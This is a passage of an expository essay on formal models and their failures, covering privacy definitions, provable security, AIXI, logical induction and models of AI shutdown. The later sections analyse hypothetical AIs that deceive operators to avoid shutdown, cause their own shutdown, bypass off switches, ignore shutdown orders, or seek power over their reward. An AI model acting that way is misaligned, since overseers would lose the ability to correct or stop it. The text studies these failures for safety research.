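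In Dwork's example, the exact height of the broadcaster Terry Gross is a secret, and a database gives women's average heights by nationality. Someone who hears only that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman learns little, but someone who also has access to the database can work out her height.

An obvious response is to stop publishing average heights. The proof shows that this won't help, because the same thing can happen with anything worth publishing. In outline:

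1. If a database is useful, its answers include things that people couldn't have guessed. Convert those answers into a string of random-looking digits, say 0110.
2. Somebody who knows the raw data takes a secret about one person, coded as 1011, and compares the two strings. Writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ gives 1101.
3. This person hands out 1101. By itself it is worthless, since it is compatible with every possible secret.
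4. Anyone who can query the database also obtains 0110. Comparing it with 1101 in the same way gives back 1011.

Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, conceded that the attacker in this proof is "arguably contrived" but concluded that usefulness itself is the obstacle to preventing disclosure. Like the bulldozer proof in the work on shutdown, the result shows that two things people want are incompatible. In this case, the better model followed in the same paper.

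Dwork noticed that Terry Gross loses her privacy even if she isn't in the database, so leaving her out doesn't protect her. What a database can promise is that her decision to take part will make little difference. To make this exact, let *K* be a procedure that answers questions with some randomness, and let *D*₁ and *D*₂ be any two databases that differ in one person's record. *K* is ε-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible answers,

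$$\Pr[K(D_1) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \Pr[K(D_2) \in S]$$

If ε = 0.1, joining the database can make any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely, because *e*^0.1 is about 1.105. That includes outcomes such as an insurer turning someone down after consulting the database.

A database can achieve this for a question like "how many patients have cancer?" by adding random noise to the true count. One person changes the count by at most 1, so for ε = 0.1 the noise moves the answer up or down by about 10 on average. That would hide the count of four in Maria's group, as it should, but would hardly matter in a national survey that found 50,000 cases.

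This definition constrains the procedure rather than the published table, and it assumes nothing about what outsiders know. It doesn't achieve Dalenius's goal, because people can still learn Terry Gross's height from the average and the rumour. But researchers had good reason to settle for a weaker goal, since they had a proof that Dalenius's was impossible to achieve.

Dwork wrote in her acknowledgements that the impossibility result, which was joint work with Moni Naor, motivated differential privacy, which she then developed with Frank McSherry. But the technique of adding noise came from a series of earlier papers, one of which had already proved much the same results for a closely related definition. So the failure of Dalenius's goal explains why differential privacy makes a relative promise, but probably not much about how to keep it.

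Work on *k*-anonymity and its successors seems to have contributed far less. Dwork's paper mentions *k*-anonymity only in passing, as one way of publishing data. ℓ-diversity appeared in the same year as differential privacy and *t*-closeness a year later, so differential privacy can't have been a response to the whole series of repairs. Dwork does credit Sweeney's spectacular breaches of privacy, but not her definition, with helping to revive computer scientists' interest in the subject. Dwork's own interest began in conversations with the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum.

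Dalenius stated his goal in one sentence, and the height example refutes it in two more. But showing that no cleverer choice of statistics could achieve the goal still required mathematics, including a formal version of the goal, borrowed from cryptography, and a formal account of usefulness.

### What people built on *k*-anonymity

Publishers kept using *k*-anonymity after better definitions appeared. In 2022 Cohen described it and its successors as widely used. Many companies that advertise legally compliant anonymization rely on it, according to *Not all privacy apps are created equal*, an article from MIT's computer science laboratory. One attraction is that the published table still has a row for each real person. Users find this format easy to work with, and differential privacy doesn't allow it.

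Defenders of such methods argued that attacks had succeeded only on improperly anonymized data. Cohen tested this argument on records from EdX, an online platform on which Harvard and MIT offered courses. US law protects students' records, so the universities' researchers, guided by their lawyers, chose 5-anonymity. Professors of computer science and statistics oversaw the work, and EdX published the records of 476,532 students.

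The table wasn't even 5-anonymous. The researchers had first made it 5-anonymous with respect to the list of courses each student took, and then with respect to 16 other sets of attributes, such as gender, country and the number of forum posts in a given course. But Cohen found 245 students whose list of courses was unique, probably because the researchers deleted some rows in the second stage, including rows that had matched these students' course lists.

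Cohen then paid $119.95 for a month of LinkedIn's search tools and looked for 135 students whose course certificates, with at most one other detail, made them unique. Cohen found three, with an estimated confidence of 90–95%. All three had listed on LinkedIn the courses they passed, and the EdX data showed that each had also failed to complete one. Three is a small number, but Cohen searched alone and by hand, and anybody could have done the same.

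A wrong definition can therefore do damage that vague talk might not. A number such as *k* = 5 made the universities look compliant, while saying "We removed the names and did our best" would have given them little legal cover.

### Can a proof make a cipher secure?

Cryptographers have relied on formal definitions of security since the 1980s. They typically define what it would mean to break a scheme, then prove that anyone who could break it could also solve a problem believed to be hard, such as factoring large numbers. They call this provable security. The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, first circulated in 2004, that this name greatly overstates what the proofs guarantee.

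One of their main examples was OAEP, a way of padding messages before encrypting them. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published it in 1994, and people believed they had proved it secure against a strong type of attack. OAEP went into widely used standards. In 2001 Victor Shoup found a gap in the argument. Other cryptographers quickly proved that OAEP was secure when combined with RSA, the cipher most people used it with, but the guarantee they proved was numerically weaker.

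Koblitz and Menezes thought that cryptographers paid too little attention to the numbers in security proofs. Suppose a proof converts any attack on a scheme into a way of factoring that takes a billion times as long as the attack. If factoring takes 2⁸⁰ steps, the proof guarantees only that an attack takes at least about 2⁵⁰ steps, which an ordinary computer can perform, so the theorem is true but gives users no useful protection.

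The cryptographer Oded Goldreich replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that mistakes in particular proofs, and careless readings of other proofs, are no argument against rigorous analysis. OAEP gives him some support. Shoup could find the gap because he had a written argument to check, and the repair showed exactly which version was safe. But people had trusted the faulty argument for seven years, and the version in use survived partly by luck.

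Koblitz and Menezes also disagreed with Goldreich about a model known to be false. Many proofs, including those for OAEP, assume that a hash function, which is a fixed public procedure for scrambling data, gives random answers. In 1998 Goldreich, Ran Canetti and Shai Halevi constructed schemes that are secure under this assumption but insecure with every real hash function. Koblitz and Menezes thought these schemes were so artificial that they remained confident in the assumption. Goldreich thought the model was useful at most as a preliminary test for discarding schemes that fail, because passing doesn't establish that a scheme is secure.

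Both positions are reasonable, because a contrived counterexample refutes a general claim without showing how often real systems fail. Such a counterexample matters more when designers can't choose to avoid the case it describes. Engineers can avoid artificial encryption schemes because they choose which schemes to build, but they don't choose the attacker's moves, and designers of a highly capable AI wouldn't choose all of its plans. The objection that a counterexample is too strange to occur is therefore much weaker when it concerns what such an AI might do than when it concerns what its designers might build.

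## AIXI and the assumption that an agent stands outside its world

In 2000, Marcus Hutter published an exact definition of the brute-force machine in the diamond example, which treats every program as a hypothesis and pursues a score. He named it AIXI. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) builds it from two older theories. Decision theory explains how to act when the probabilities are known, and Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction supplies probabilities when they aren't. No computer can run AIXI, so it is a case of unbounded analysis.

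### Reading the formula

At each step the agent sends an action *a* to its environment, and the environment returns an observation *o* and a reward *r*. At step *k* of a life that lasts *m* steps, AIXI chooses

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\, U(q,\, a_1 \dots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It is easiest to read from right to left.

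- *q* is a program that might be running the world, and ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits. A 10-bit program gets a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, and a 20-bit program gets about one in a million. AIXI favours simple worlds in this way.
- *U* is a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that would respond to these actions with exactly these observations and rewards. A program that contradicts something AIXI has already seen drops out.
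- The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the end.
- The alternating maxima and sums look ahead, much as Shannon's perfect chess program does. AIXI takes the best action on its own turns. On the environment's turns it averages over the possible responses by weight, where Shannon's program assumes the worst one.

Suppose only two programs still fit everything AIXI has seen, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter has four times the weight, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. With one step left, an action that earns 1 if the shorter program is correct and nothing otherwise has an expected reward of 0.8. An action that earns 3 if the longer program is correct and nothing otherwise has an expected reward of 0.6, so AIXI takes the first action.

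### What the formula takes for granted

In April 2002 Hutter wrote to a mailing list that his only assumption in AIXI was that the environment comes from a computable probability distribution, but AIXI's definition contains several others.

MIRI's *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to contrast an agent outside its world with one inside it. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy is part of the world she acts on. She is smaller than that world and made of the same parts, and she can damage or improve herself.

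Like Alexei, AIXI stands outside its world. Each world it considers is a program that some computer could run, but AIXI itself is uncomputable, so none of those worlds contains AIXI. It is also larger than its world, because it works out every possible world in full detail.

The definition also assumes that reward tracks what the designers want. Dai (2002) raised this problem in *Re: decision theory papers*, the day after Hutter's message. He argued that the agent's real goals are hidden in the part of the environment that gives out rewards. Unless that part is as intelligent as the agent, the agent will find ways to collect rewards without achieving anything, as drug abusers do. Assuming an evaluator that intelligent only moves the problem to the evaluator. Hutter later gave a similar warning himself. Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter (2021) reviewed the arguments that agents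 like AIXI would seek unlimited power, including over people, to control their own reward.

The best-known illustration of AIXI's separation from the world is a thought experiment in which an approximation of AIXI runs on a computer that controls a robot arm. Critics predicted that it would readily drop an anvil on that computer, because it gives no weight to the possibility that its own computation happens there. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI called this trait immortalism.

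Cole Wyeth of the University of Waterloo, who defends AIXI as a research tool, showed in *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* that part of this objection is wrong. AIXI can expect its observations to stop, because it gives some weight to programs that output a few observations and then hang forever. But in all its hypotheses the actions come from outside, so damage to the computer can't change how AIXI chooses them. If an anvil would destroy half the computer's memory, AIXI still plans as though it will choose perfectly afterwards. Wyeth thought a small patch might be enough. An agent that notices its arm sometimes doesn't move as it chose can learn that the world interferes with its actions. People also survived for thousands of years while believing that their minds were separate from their bodies, presumably because pain kept them from testing that belief.

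### A fear that no evidence can remove

A program's length depends on the programming language, so AIXI's measure of simplicity does too. This hardly matters for prediction alone. A translator of fixed length lets any language run programs written in any other, so changing the language changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI has no such guarantee.

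Their main construction begins with any rule of behaviour that a computer can follow, such as "never move". They then define an environment, which I will call hell, that behaves like the ordinary mixture of all environments as long as the agent keeps the rule, but gives zero reward forever after a single violation. They choose the starting weights so that hell outweighs the ordinary mixture by 1 to ε, where ε is small.

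With ε = 0.1, AIXI gives hell a probability of about 91%. On a scale where the best possible future is worth 1, breaking the rule is worth at most about 0.09, because it pays only if hell isn't real. In general,

$$V(\text{break}) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} < \varepsilon$$

so AIXI keeps the rule whenever keeping it promises more than ε. It never finds out that it is mistaken, because hell and the ordinary mixture predict exactly the same observations for an agent that obeys.

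A second construction, for an agent with a fixed lifespan, uses a programming language in which every program begins with a random key that scrambles the agent's actions, so all actions look equally good. Leike and Hutter admitted that this language is unnatural, since even its shortest program must be longer than the agent's lifespan. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, adds a prior that stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited time and memory, from acting at all.

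Hutter had earlier proved that AIXI is optimal in several senses. One is Pareto optimality, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy has this property, including one that never moves. They also showed that AIXI can score close to the minimum on a measure of intelligence that was supposed to rank it first, if the measure uses a different programming language. They concluded that their results undermined all existing claims of optimality for AIXI.

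This is a good case for formal work. People have long known that someone who fears hell may never test the belief. It is much less obvious that the same thing can happen to an agent with unlimited computing power that gives every computable world some weight, and it took a derivation to show it. The result contributed less to later models. Leike and Hutter suggested making the agent explore more than its beliefs recommend, but the exploring agents they cited already existed, and exploration is a bad idea if some of the traps are real.

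### Putting the agent among its own hypotheses

Adding AIXI to the list of hypotheses it considers doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that reasons over the longer list is more powerful than anything on it, and so is missing from the list again. The same problem arises when two AIXIs play a game, because neither can consider the other. Game theorists say that a player has a "grain of truth" if the player's hypotheses include the true situation, and here neither AIXI has one.

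MIRI researchers found a way around this in 2015 with reflective oracles. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that can query the oracle themselves. This seems to allow a contradiction, because if a program queries whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0 and then does the opposite of what the answer implies, any fixed answer is false. A reflective oracle answers this question at random, with equal chances of yes and no. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle's rules allow random answers when a probability equals the threshold in the question.

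*A formal solution to the grain of truth problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) used this device to build agents that can reason about one another. It also showed that an ordinary program can approximate such an oracle with guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, though nobody can tell when they have settled. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, 2025) extended that result to oracles for programs with more than two possible outputs.

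Self-knowledge also creates difficulties. Demski and Garrabrant illustrated them with an agent choosing between $5 and $10. The agent looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5 I get *x*, and if I take the 10 I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is larger, it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10. It should end up with $10.

1. Suppose it finds a proof that the 5 yields $5 and the 10 yields $0. It then takes the 5.
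2. That makes the statement true. The agent does get $5, and in logic an "if" claim counts as true when its condition is false, so the claim about the 10 is true as well.
3. So a proof of the statement would make the statement true. By a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955, a statement is provable whenever one can prove that about it.
4. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

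People would probably not have arrived at this by informal reflection. But the example comes from work on agents that reason by proof, so it can't be credited to AIXI.

The most ambitious successor to AIXI so far comes from a team at Google that includes Hutter. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents whose hypotheses are whole universes that contain the agent, so the agent predicts its own actions along with everything else. It combines reflective oracles with an earlier agent that is uncertain about its own behaviour, from *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues). One result concerns the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A standard agent defects even against an exact copy of itself, but the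 embedded agent cooperates because it takes its own choice as evidence of what the copy will choose. This is evidential decision theory, and the arm-building agent in the shutdown paper reasoned in a similar way.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026), an overview of routes to superintelligence, still treats AIXI as the best available account of machine intelligence in the limit. It lists AIXI's inability to consider itself or other AIXIs as a defect, and credits Meulemans and colleagues with addressing both problems. So a later model did take up the assumption that AIXI had exposed, 25 years after the original.

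The repair removes only some of the differences between Alexei and Emmy. The new agent is made of the same stuff as its world, but it still starts with hypotheses that describe entire universes, while Emmy can't fit even one accurate model of her world in her head. It also still pursues a reward, so Dai's objection applies to it.

### Was the mathematics needed to see it?

The idea that minds are part of the physical world is centuries old. Dai found the problem with the reward channel in one day, without a derivation. He also asked how an agent could care about things it will never observe, such as events after its death. He arrived at both objections by reading the definition and comparing it with ordinary life.

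Still, Dai was responding to a formal model, and he could say exactly where the agent's goals had gone because Hutter had drawn a line between agent and environment. Even Bensinger, one of AIXI's main critics, wrote in *The Problem with AIXI* that it had "added quite a bit of rigor and precision" to discussion of general AI. AIXI helped by giving critics a precise model to criticize, and the theorems about it contributed little to that.

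Informal critics of AIXI also made mistakes that can be found by checking its definition. Paul Christiano argued that AIXI would study physics, conclude that a computer was producing its actions, and become nihilistic because its choices seemed to make no difference. Wyeth pointed out that AIXI's hypotheses take its actions as input and don't have to explain them, so adding a physical explanation only makes a hypothesis longer.

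*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) provides the most awkward evidence. The simplest way to embed AIXI is to treat its actions and observations as a single sequence and predict all of it by Solomonoff's method. Nobody had proved that this agent, which Wyeth and Hutter call joint AIXI, would fail, but people had usually assumed it would, and that assumption motivated the study of the version with reflective oracles.

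Wyeth and Hutter studied an environment that repeats the agent's last action back to it, and proved that if an adversary picks the actions, joint AIXI may never learn to predict this reliably. They also found a small correction that changes the result. Solomonoff's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop. If they are scaled up to add to 1, joint AIXI learns any deterministic environment, whatever the adversary does. Even without this correction, a real agent would pick its own actions and might never pick the ones that cause trouble. So a decade after MIRI built the sophisticated repair, it was still unknown whether joint AIXI, the simple one, fails in practice.

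I would therefore credit informal reasoning with the observation that AIXI stands outside its world. But people needed mathematics to identify the bad priors, to construct the oracle that lets agents model each other, and to discover that a failure they had taken for granted was unproven. No one has yet shown that any of this makes an actual AI system safer.

### Two halves of reasoning about mathematics

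Even when Alexei is unsure which game he is playing, he knows what each possible game would do next. AIXI likewise never has to guess the result of a long calculation. Real reasoners do, and ordinary probability theory doesn't tell them how. The statistician I. J. Good had noticed this problem by 1950. Solomonoff's method doesn't solve it either. Soares noted that, given a sequence of true and false statements, the method assigns zero probability to the standard axioms of arithmetic all being true, because there are infinitely many of them and it treats them as independent.

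In 2014, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski gave up their early proposal for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Under that proposal, learning that A implies B could sharply lower the probability of B, which makes no sense.

MIRI next developed two partial methods, one that respects logical relations and one that learns frequencies such as those of π's digits. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) gives an example of the first. That method eventually assigns the claims "this program outputs an odd number" and "this program outputs an even number" probabilities that add up to at most 1, even before anyone can run the program. The techniques behind each method did not help with the other.

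Garrabrant found the connection in February 2016. Each probability can be treated as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. If "this digit is odd" costs 70 cents and "this digit is even" costs 60 cents, a trader can sell one share of each for $1.30 and pay out at most $1. If "this digit is a 7" costs 50 cents for digit after digit, a trader who keeps selling makes about 40 cents a share on average. A single rule that no trader can get rich therefore excludes both failures.

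In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues turned this into a definition. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader who uses a reasonably fast strategy and risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits from the reasoner's prices. To construct one, they combined all such traders into a single "supertrader" and set each day's prices so that the supertrader had nothing to gain. Jessica Taylor contributed a step that relies on continuity, as reflective oracles do.

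They had collected 17 properties that people wanted from such a reasoner, not all of which can hold at once. They designed the algorithm to have only two, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten others followed. That is strong evidence that the definition captured something the separate methods had missed.

It is less clear that the two methods were wrong models. Each did what its designers proved it would do, and was wrong only as an account of good reasoning in general. Philosophers had also used betting arguments to defend probability theory since the 1930s, and Ian Hacking had looked for a weaker version for limited reasoners in 1967. The failed combination added a specific test that a new definition had to pass. The published record slightly obscures this, since MIRI presented the combination as an open problem in April 2016, two months after Garrabrant had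 his idea.

Logical induction bears on one alignment question, whether an agent can trust a system like itself. Logical inductors provably learn to trust their own future beliefs, which supports Soares's hunch about agents that reason with probabilities. But Garrabrant and colleagues called their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm doesn't make decisions. Most of its guarantees hold only eventually, with weak bounds on how long that takes, so an AI that must decide now whether to approve its successor can't rely on them.

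## Models of an AI that lets itself be switched off

Researchers have been building and breaking models of an AI that accepts shutdown since 2010. Many of the later models answer earlier ones directly, so this is a good place to see what becomes of a wrong model in alignment. The 2015 shutdown paper set the standard that most of them aim for. Soares and colleagues wanted a utility function that gives an AI these dispositions:

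1. It shuts down when somebody presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent a press.
3. It has no reason to cause one.
4. It builds other machines, or new versions of itself, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it does its normal task.

### Compensating the AI for its shutdown

The obvious design rewards the AI for its task until the operators press the shutdown button, and for shutting down afterwards. Suppose the task is worth 5, shutting down is worth 1, and the operators press the button half the time. The AI then expects a reward of 3. If it can deceive the operators into never pressing the button, and deceiving them lowers its reward by 1, it gets 4, so it deceives them. If shutting down is worth 9 instead, the AI expects 7 but can get 9 by provoking the operators into pressing the button. Even if the two rewards are balanced at first, they won't stay balanced,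 because an AI that wins the lottery, for example, then has more to lose from a shutdown.

Utility indifference keeps recalculating the reward. Armstrong's 2010 version compares possible worlds that have the same history up to the moment when the trigger might fire. Call the worlds in which it fires *E*₁ and the others *E*₀, and let *U* be the average of the AI's original utility *u* over a set of worlds, weighted by probability. In each world ω where the trigger fires, the AI's new utility is

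$$v(\omega) = u(\omega) - U(E_1) + U(E_0)$$

The AI gives up what it expected from a shutdown and receives what it expected from carrying on.

Armstrong also considered changing the AI's beliefs, so that it would be sure the trigger wouldn't fire. In the post *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, he wrote that this would have the same effect, but he didn't like making an AI believe something impossible. A very intelligent AI might work out why people had tampered with its beliefs. It would also still prefer one outcome to the other, so it might change its beliefs back.

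Adjusting the utilities didn't entirely solve this problem, since the AI in the 2015 paper still acts as if nobody will press the button. It therefore won't put in the small effort needed to make a bulldozer obedient. Suppose the effort would lower the AI's utility by 0.01, and a disobedient bulldozer would lower it by 1,000 after a press. The correction makes up for whatever the AI loses in the event of a press, so it covers the 1,000 but not the 0.01. The AI would skip the effort however small it was and however much damage the bulldozer would do.

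Armstrong had partly foreseen this. In 2010 he wrote that it "feels evident" that a self-improving AI would keep the correction, but warned that this wasn't automatically true and called for great care. According to Soares and colleagues, the version in Armstrong (2015), *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, avoids the bulldozer failure, but the AI still takes bad gambles, as if its beliefs were false.

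Soares and colleagues thought the other failure, in which the agent builds an arm to press its own button after an unlucky coin toss, might be easier to fix. They suggested basing the correction on what would happen if nobody pressed the button, instead of on what the agent can infer from nobody having pressed it. The simplest version of this isn't enough. If something prevented a press, the agent would expect 5 from the toss whether or not it had built the arm, so a press is always worth 5. With the arm, it gets 10 after heads and 5 after tails, an average of 7.5, which is still more than the 5 it gets by watching.

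The compensation has to depend on how the coin landed, so that a press after tails is worth 0. Armstrong's 2010 formula does this because it compares only worlds with the same history. But once the arm exists, no worlds remain in which the coin lands tails and the button stays unpressed, so the formula divides zero by zero. Armstrong had warned about this kind of breakdown, which was one of his reasons for recommending a quantum trigger.

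Later papers define the limits of this approach more precisely. *Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which utility indifference produces an AI that follows shutdown instructions. One is that the AI can still obey no matter what it did earlier, which excludes the disobedient bulldozer by assumption. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) constructs a related agent that provably meets all five requirements under stated conditions. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a broader impossibility proof. It shows that no single reward added up over time can meet all five requirements in all environments where an AI can, among other things, rewire its own reward. *Absolutist AI* (2023) describes the effort to balance the two outcomes as having reached "something of an impasse" and proposes an AI that would rather nobody pressed the button but has a duty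 not to interfere.

### A robot that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) keeps the off switch but changes how the robot interprets a press. In the models above, a press is a chance event, like a lightning strike. A robot that sees it this way never gains by leaving the decision to a person, because waiting gives it a mixture of acting and not acting, and it could do at least as well by choosing the better of the two. The robot in the game tries to maximize a person's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is, so a press is evidence that its plan was bad.

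The robot can act at once and bypass the switch, turn itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it act or switches it off.

Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth

$$0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 20 = 7$$

If the person always decides correctly, waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, so the robot defers even though it is 90% sure that the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with such a person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

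Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability *p*. Waiting is then worth

$$0.9 \times 10 \times (1-p) - 0.1 \times 20 \times p = 9 - 11p$$

Waiting is worth more than 7 only if *p*, the chance that the person errs, is below 2/11, or about 0.18. If the person errs a fifth of the time, waiting is worth 6.8, so the robot bypasses the switch.

The threshold also depends on how unsure the robot is. If it is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*p*, so it defers only to someone who errs less than about 2% of the time. A completely certain robot defers only to a person who never errs.

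Hadfield-Menell and colleagues didn't think a robot should always defer. They argued that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, for example, shouldn't give the child an off switch. They also found that designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because it then can't tell which actions are worth proposing. In their simulations, this drawback grew with the number of actions the robot could choose from.

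Other papers extended the game without changing its main lesson. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves it for any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that if the person is only partly rational, a robot that leaves its switch alone must be uncertain about what the person wants.

### When the robot's doubts are about the wrong thing

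Soares and colleagues had considered uncertainty about the utility function in 2015 and rejected it, using an example with no mathematics. In the example, an AI's job is to maximize people's inner satisfaction, and its programmers expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The AI would try to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist attempts to stop it from drugging them. This is because the programmers' mistake was to make satisfaction the goal, and the AI is uncertain only about what satisfies people.

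*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) illustrates this objection with a calculation. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong and the robot calculates 2 + 52θ instead. It then values the risky action at either 2 or 54, both more than the safe action's 1.

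This robot is uncertain about θ and treats the human's orders as evidence about it, as the off-switch game requires. It still ignores an order to shut down, because stopping is not the better choice under any value of θ. The disaster happens in 5% of cases and causes an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the human can gain in all the other cases together.

A switch that the robot can't overrule would help. The human orders the safe action and then shuts down any robot that disobeys, which is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if the robot can reach its goal by a route on which the switch doesn't work, the faulty robot takes that route. Carey tried to remove this incentive with a simple form of utility indifference, and found that the outcome depended on trivial details. The robot stays on the route with the switch if the detour is slightly worse for it, but avoids the switch if it gains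 anything from the detour, perhaps because it can put the button's parts to another use.

The theorem about the off-switch game still holds, but it assumes that the robot interprets evidence correctly. Carey pointed out that designers who could guarantee this would have little need for an off switch, since its purpose is to stop the robot when other precautions fail.

### What the human doesn't know

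The game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In their main example, an assistant has some code that would delete files on a person's computer. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows whether the code is for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

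| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person has to decide without knowing which code it is. The average payoff is −1 on version 1.0, so the person refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so the person agrees. This policy is worth 1 overall.

They can do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The person can then infer from a question that the code is new, so the person still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Under the best policy, the assistant therefore acts without consulting a perfectly rational person half the time.

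If the assistant can tell the person which code it has, it can go back to always asking without any loss. But Garber and colleagues showed that giving people more information doesn't always make an AI more willing to defer. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the person sees only the first digit of the version number, but runs one kind of code without asking when the person sees the whole number. They also found cases where the assistant asks less often because it can send the person more messages.

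These results are less alarming than they sound, because the assistant acts alone only when doing so raises the payoff it shares with the person. In the file example, most people would probably want it to act alone. Garber and colleagues replied that the payoff may leave out some of what people care about, and in that case an AI that avoids its off switch to raise the payoff may do harm. They left open how often this happens in practice.

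### Listening without obeying

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, examined what the robot has to assume about the person's answer. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer is always right. If the chance of a misleading answer is above about 1.2%, Rob does better by booking without asking. An answer could mislead because Rob mishears Alice, or because she is lying or deceiving herself.

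This is the same calculation that gave 9 − 11*p*, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already allowed for human error. They had also compared deference with a theorem which shows that, under certain conditions, free information never makes an agent's decisions worse on average. But Neth concluded that a reason to learn what people want isn't a reason to obey them, because someone who receives information can ignore it, whereas a robot that defers has to do what the person decides. With a 2% chance of a misleading answer, Rob loses nothing by listening to Alice, because it will book the hotel whatever she says.

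Whether Rob obeys depends on its initial beliefs about Alice. This undermines the point of the game, which was to make an AI safe without requiring designers to specify human preferences correctly. Specifying the right initial beliefs about those preferences may be just as hard.

The theorem about information also requires an agent to be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a real AI can't be certain of this. Neth concluded that designers who want provable safety face a dilemma. They can prove interesting guarantees if they make strong assumptions, but many real AIs may not satisfy those assumptions. If they make weak assumptions, they can't prove much. He granted that some assumptions in between might avoid both problems.

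### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley went back to the 2015 problem and asked which assumptions about an agent's preferences make it so hard. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, considered an agent that can leave its button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. These choices affect only the probability of a press. He proved three theorems, which say roughly the following:

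- An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it.
- An agent that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
- An agent that is patient enough to be useful will pay a cost now to influence a later press, and the more patient it is, the more it will pay.

The theorems cover more agents than the 2015 theorems do, because they don't assume that the agent maximizes expected utility. Their conditions are explicit, and any agent that reliably leaves its shutdown button alone has to violate at least one. Thornley recommended asking of each condition whether developers could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether that would help. On a first look, he found no condition for which both answers were clearly yes.

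Thornley chose to give up completeness, the condition that for any two options an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. People often violate it. Someone who can't choose between a career in law and one in music probably still couldn't choose if the law career paid $100 more a year. If they had been exactly indifferent, the extra $100 would have made them prefer law. Thornley calls this inability to rank two options a preferential gap. A gap can survive small changes, whereas utility indifference needs an exact balance, so any small change gives the AI a reason to interfere with its button.

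One proposal is to train agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length. Such an agent prefers getting three coins in a two-step life to getting two, but has no preference between three coins in a two-step life and a hundred coins in a five-step life. It therefore has no reason to give up coins to live longer.

### A test of the proposal and its price

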